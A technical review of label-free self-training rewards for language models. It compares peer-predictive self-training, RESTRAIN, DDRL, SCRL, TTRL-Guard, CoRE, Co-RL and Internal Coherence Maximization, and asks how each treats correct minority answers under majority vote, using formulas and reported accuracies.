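In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the vote with a sequence of answers, the last of which counts as the group's. Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each question in turn, each seeing what any earlier models wrote. The order of the models is random and changes with each pass through the questions.

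Each earlier model then measures how much its own answer helps it predict the combined one:

r = log P(combined answer | question and own answer) − log P(combined answer | question)

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(r/3))

The model trains on its own answer with this weight, while the last model trains on the combined answer with full weight. An answer with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73. Feng and colleagues reason that a model needs to change less if its answer already fits the group's answer.

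They compared the method with fine-tuning on majority answers. These are the average accuracies of the three models on simultaneous equations (SimulEq), the MATH-500 problems with whole-number answers, and arithmetic word problems (MultiArith):

| Questions | Before training | Fine-tuned on majority answers | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | 15.6% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| MATH-500, whole-number answers | 26.0% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
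| MultiArith | 64.5% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The gains are modest, and some are smaller than the variation between runs. On MultiArith, for example, Gemma improved by 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Progress mostly levelled off within five passes. Three larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, improved similarly.

The majority-vote baseline was also weak. It fine-tuned each model on one random response that matched the majority answer, whereas GRPO with a majority-vote reward also makes the losing answers less likely. Zuo and colleagues got much larger gains that way with other models.

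The last model can adopt any earlier answer or give a new one, so the combined answer can be one that most models reject. Feng and colleagues argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so the last model might recognise a correct minority answer. They don't report how often this happened. Their convergence theorem doesn't show that it happens, because in its equations a model's ability can never fall.

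Even when the last model chooses the right answer, training gives more weight to wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 24 to the lily puzzle and the last one correctly answers 47. If writing 24 lowers the probability that the first two models give to 47, r is negative and they train more heavily on their own wrong answers. An early model that had written 47 would train on it with a smaller weight. Under Feng and colleagues' published algorithm, each update makes the model's own answer more likely, although they describe the larger updates as corrections towards the group's answer.

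Training the last model on the combined answer may outweigh this, since different models go last in different passes. Reading other models' answers before writing their own could also help the models. Feng and colleagues did not run the same procedure with equal weights, so their results don't show whether the peer-prediction score increased the gains or reduced them.

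## Which other label-free rewards protect minority answers?

Several methods repair majority vote without using any theory of honest reporting. Those that soften the vote, or ignore it when it is close, mostly just slow the loss of a correct minority answer. To turn that answer into the majority, a method needs information besides the vote counts, such as the model's confidence, a different model's answer, a program's check of the answer, or the answer's consistency with answers to other questions.

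### Softening or withholding the vote

Suppose that six of 20 samples (30%) give the right answer, ten share one wrong answer, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. In a closer case, six are still right, but eight share one wrong answer and the other six each give a different one. Four methods treat these groups differently from majority vote.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses each answer in the group in turn as the pseudo-label. It calculates the GRPO advantages for each and averages them, giving more weight to frequent answers. If no answer appears in at least 3 of 16 samples, it penalizes every sample instead. It also makes smaller updates on questions where the untrained model's answers disagreed.

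The second method, DDRL, filters answers by frequency. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) noticed that very common answers are usually right and very rare ones usually wrong, while those in between are hard to judge. DDRL trains on half of the samples and drops the others. Up to half of the samples it keeps come from the majority and get an advantage of +1, and the rest are the rarest answers, which get −1.

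*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL). SCRL rewards the majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It penalises an answer only if fewer than 12.5% of the samples gave it and the model was more uncertain than average while writing those samples.

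The fourth is TTRL-Guard, the fix that Lin and colleagues based on the flip rate. While a question's majority answer keeps changing, TTRL-Guard shrinks updates and adds a second reward for losing answers that have at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on questions that were once contested but have since settled.

The table shows the average advantage of each sample in the two groups, counting dropped samples as zero:

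| Reward | Right answer, 6 against 10 | Leading wrong answer | Right answer, 6 against 8 | Leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.82 | +1.22 |
| RESTRAIN | −0.09 | +0.26 | +0.06 | +0.22 |
| DDRL | −0.17 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.63 |
| SCRL | −0.88 | +1.00 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| TTRL-Guard | −0.49 | +0.67 | −0.35 | +0.85 |

These figures assume that RESTRAIN weights each answer by its share of the group, that SCRL classifies all the scattered answers as uncertain, and that TTRL-Guard gives its second reward a fifth of the total weight. They leave out a small confidence bonus in SCRL.

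The leading wrong answer gets at least as high an advantage as the right one in every row. Even a right answer with an advantage of zero becomes less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the wrong answer's is growing. These rewards therefore slow the right answer's decline, and in the meantime training on other questions or a few lucky votes might put it ahead. TTRL-Guard would have to give its second reward about 48% of the weight before the right answer got the higher advantage.

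Some of the protection also depends on how scattered the other answers are. If 14 samples gave one wrong answer and six gave the right one, DDRL would have no rarer answers to penalise, so it would penalise five of the six right samples. When 30% of samples give the right answer, SCRL withholds its reward only if 42.5% or fewer give the leading answer.

### Did the repairs work?

All four methods beat majority vote on average, but the gains don't show that they rescued correct minorities.

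Yu, Su and colleagues used RESTRAIN to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics questions without labels. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for majority-vote training and 51.4% for training with gold labels. But the majority-vote run collapsed after about 50 steps, so much of RESTRAIN's lead may come from staying stable. When the researchers kept RESTRAIN's other parts but used the majority answer as the only pseudo-label, accuracy fell to 37.5%, slightly worse than before training. Giving every answer equal weight made training collapse even sooner.

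With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DDRL's gains came mostly from a final stage that fine-tunes the model on responses matching its own majority answers, which does not help a minority answer. The model averaged 45.9% on three mathematics benchmarks with majority-vote training and 52.9% with DDRL. Filtering alone reached 46.1%, fixing the advantages at +1 and −1 raised this to 47.0%, and the final stage added the remaining 5.9 points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the filter provided most of the improvement, from 35.3% to 38.7%.

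Yan and colleagues report that SCRL averaged 49.3% over five benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 samples per question, against 41.6% for majority vote. Most of that gap comes from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which majority-vote training broke down. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, SCRL scored 26.9% and majority vote 16.8%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B did worse on Minerva with SCRL than with majority vote. Yan and colleagues think the model's correct answers were split among slightly different numbers and formulas, so SCRL withheld its reward too often.

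Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they tracked individual questions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of questions that got clearly worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The model's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 29.2%, compared with 24.1% for majority vote. These results are consistent with TTRL-Guard slowing the loss of right answers. They found that it helps most on questions the model initially gets right 30% to 70% of the time.

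### Letting confidence decide

When SCRL withholds its reward, its confidence bonus can decide which answer gains more. The bonus favours responses with low entropy, where the model was less uncertain about each next word fragment. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's right responses to AIME 2024 had an average entropy of 0.208, and its wrong ones 0.288. With those values, the right answer in the closer contest would get an advantage of +0.78 and the leading wrong answer +0.56. The right answer could then overtake the wrong one, but only because its responses had lower entropy.

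*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) makmore use of confidence. It links samples that give the same answer, and the links are stronger between samples whose reasoning uses similar text and whose word fragments the model found more probable. It then repeatedly shifts weight towards samples with strong links until one answer wins. Samples with that answer get a reward of up to 1, depending on how well they fit the group, and all others get 0.

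The procedure starts with equal weight on every sample, so a larger group has an advantage. In a simplified case with two competing answers, the right one wins if:

similarity of right samples > similarity of wrong samples × (wrong count − 1) / (right count − 1) × e^(−gap / 0.25)

The confidence gap is the average log-probability of a word fragment in the right samples minus the average in the wrong ones. With six right samples, ten wrong ones and no confidence gap, the right samples win only if their similarity score is 1.8 times that of the wrong samples. This is almost impossible because CoRE's settings keep every similarity score between 0.55 and 1. If the two groups have equal similarity scores, a confidence gap of 0.15 is enough for the right samples to win. Mehrish and Vascon measured a gap that cuts the required similarity ratio to 29% of what it is with no gap, so the six right samples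 would win easily and receive the only positive rewards.

If the wrong samples are the more confident ones, the same formula protects them. This could easily happen with the lily puzzle, since a model that wrongly answers 24 may write its short solution with high confidence.

Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority vote. With only similarity or only confidence, CoRE did about as well as majority vote. Its largest lead over majority vote was 7.5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, but a simple confidence-weighted vote scored higher there (36.2%, against 28.7% for CoRE).

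### Taking the label from another model

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models at once and rewards each model's samples for matching the other model's majority answer. If that majority answer is right, this reward is the same as one based on the gold label. A right answer that appears in 30% of a model's samples then gets an advantage of +1.53, however popular the wrong answer is.

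Yang and colleagues prove when this leads both models to the right answer. They consider a single question with two possible answers and assume that the models learn at the same rate. Both models converge on the right answer if the probabilities they give it add up to more than 1, and on the wrong answer if the sum is less than 1. For example, if one model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, the other must give it more than 70% for both to converge on it.

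The paper gives an example in which two models have opposite strengths, each right 90% of the time on one half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other. Trained on its own votes, each model would end up right on half of the questions, but together they would get all of them right. If the figures were 60% and 30%, which sum to only 0.9, each model alone would still end up right on half, but together they would get every question wrong. In this theoretical model, Co-RL recovers a minority answer when the partner that is right favours its answer more strongly than the other favours the mistake.

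In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues paired Qwen and Llama models, trained them on mathematics questions, and gave one model in each pair a version of the questions that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and science:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Co-RL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
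| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The outside information here comes from the partner's different mistakes. Before training, exactly one of the two models was right on 29% to 31% of problems when they came from different families, and on 19% to 25% when they were copies of the same model. Across 12 runs, pairs whose majority answers agreed less at the end of training gained more over majority vote (a correlation of 0.88). A weaker partner could also help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained alongside Qwen2.5-3B, and 55.8% when the smaller model was a fixed teacher.

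Co-RL's reward is a form of output agreement in which the peer is another model's majority answer, though the method doesn't draw on elicitation theory. Two models could both earn full rewards by always giving the same answer. Yang and colleagues saw no such collapse in their runs, whereas majority-vote training of the 7B Qwen model broke down. Co-RL also can't correct a wrong answer that both models give most often, and different models often share mistakes.

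A program could provide a more independent check. Lin and colleagues cite work by Liao and others that verifies answers with outside tools. For the lily puzzle, a short program could double the patch each day and record when it covers half the lake. This would confirm 47 even if few samples gave that answer. On questions that a tool can settle, the reward would work like a gold label. But if the model writes the program itself, the program may contain the same mistake.

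### Finding labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) ignores how often the model gives an answer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, present a pretrained model with many claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and search for a set of "true" and "false" labels with a high score:

score = α × sum over all claims of log P(label | claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

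The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets its weight. The second part applies simple rules, for example that two different answers to a problem can't both be true. The search starts with eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes ones that lower it. The researchers then train a model on the finished labels.

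For the lily puzzle, the claims would be "the answer is 24" and "the answer is 47". Suppose that, given the other labelled claims, the model assigns the first a 30% probability of being true and the second 70%. Marking 47 true and 24 false then adds 2 × log 0.7 ≈ −0.71 to the sum, while the opposite labels add 2 × log 0.3 ≈ −2.41. ICM would choose 47 even if only 30% of samples gave it, and training on that label would raise that share. If the model still assigned 24 the higher probability, ICM would choose the wrong answer.

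The search can also revise its early choices, whereas majority-vote training rarely reverses an answer that has taken the lead. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA's misconception questions fell only moderately.

They compared ICM with gold labels and with a majority vote over ten labels from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model. All three sets of labels trained Llama models to judge whether claims were true:

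| Claims | ICM | Majority of GPT-4o's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |

A model trained this way to judge proposed answers can supply rewards for training a model to produce them. Wen and colleagues used their method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, although it scored lower on mathematics and code.

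ICM's score resembles a peer-prediction rule that rewards predictable reports without subtracting how predictable they would be anyway. Giving every claim the same label can therefore score well, as an uninformative equilibrium can in peer prediction. ICM's rules about contradictions are meant to prevent this. When Wen and colleagues removed those rules for comparisons between chatbot responses, the search almost always gave everything the same label.

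ICM uses no outside labels, so it adds to the vote only the pretrained model's information about what the claims have in common. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the pretrained model as a prior that makes some sets of labels more plausible than others before any evidence arrives. This prior has to contain the right concept for ICM to work. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance.

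The labels can also be consistent for the wrong reason. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including a substitute for ICM that uses less compute and repeatedly relabels examples. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Accuracy on mathematics fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. A set of trick questions like the lily puzzle could also produce labels that are consistent and wrong.
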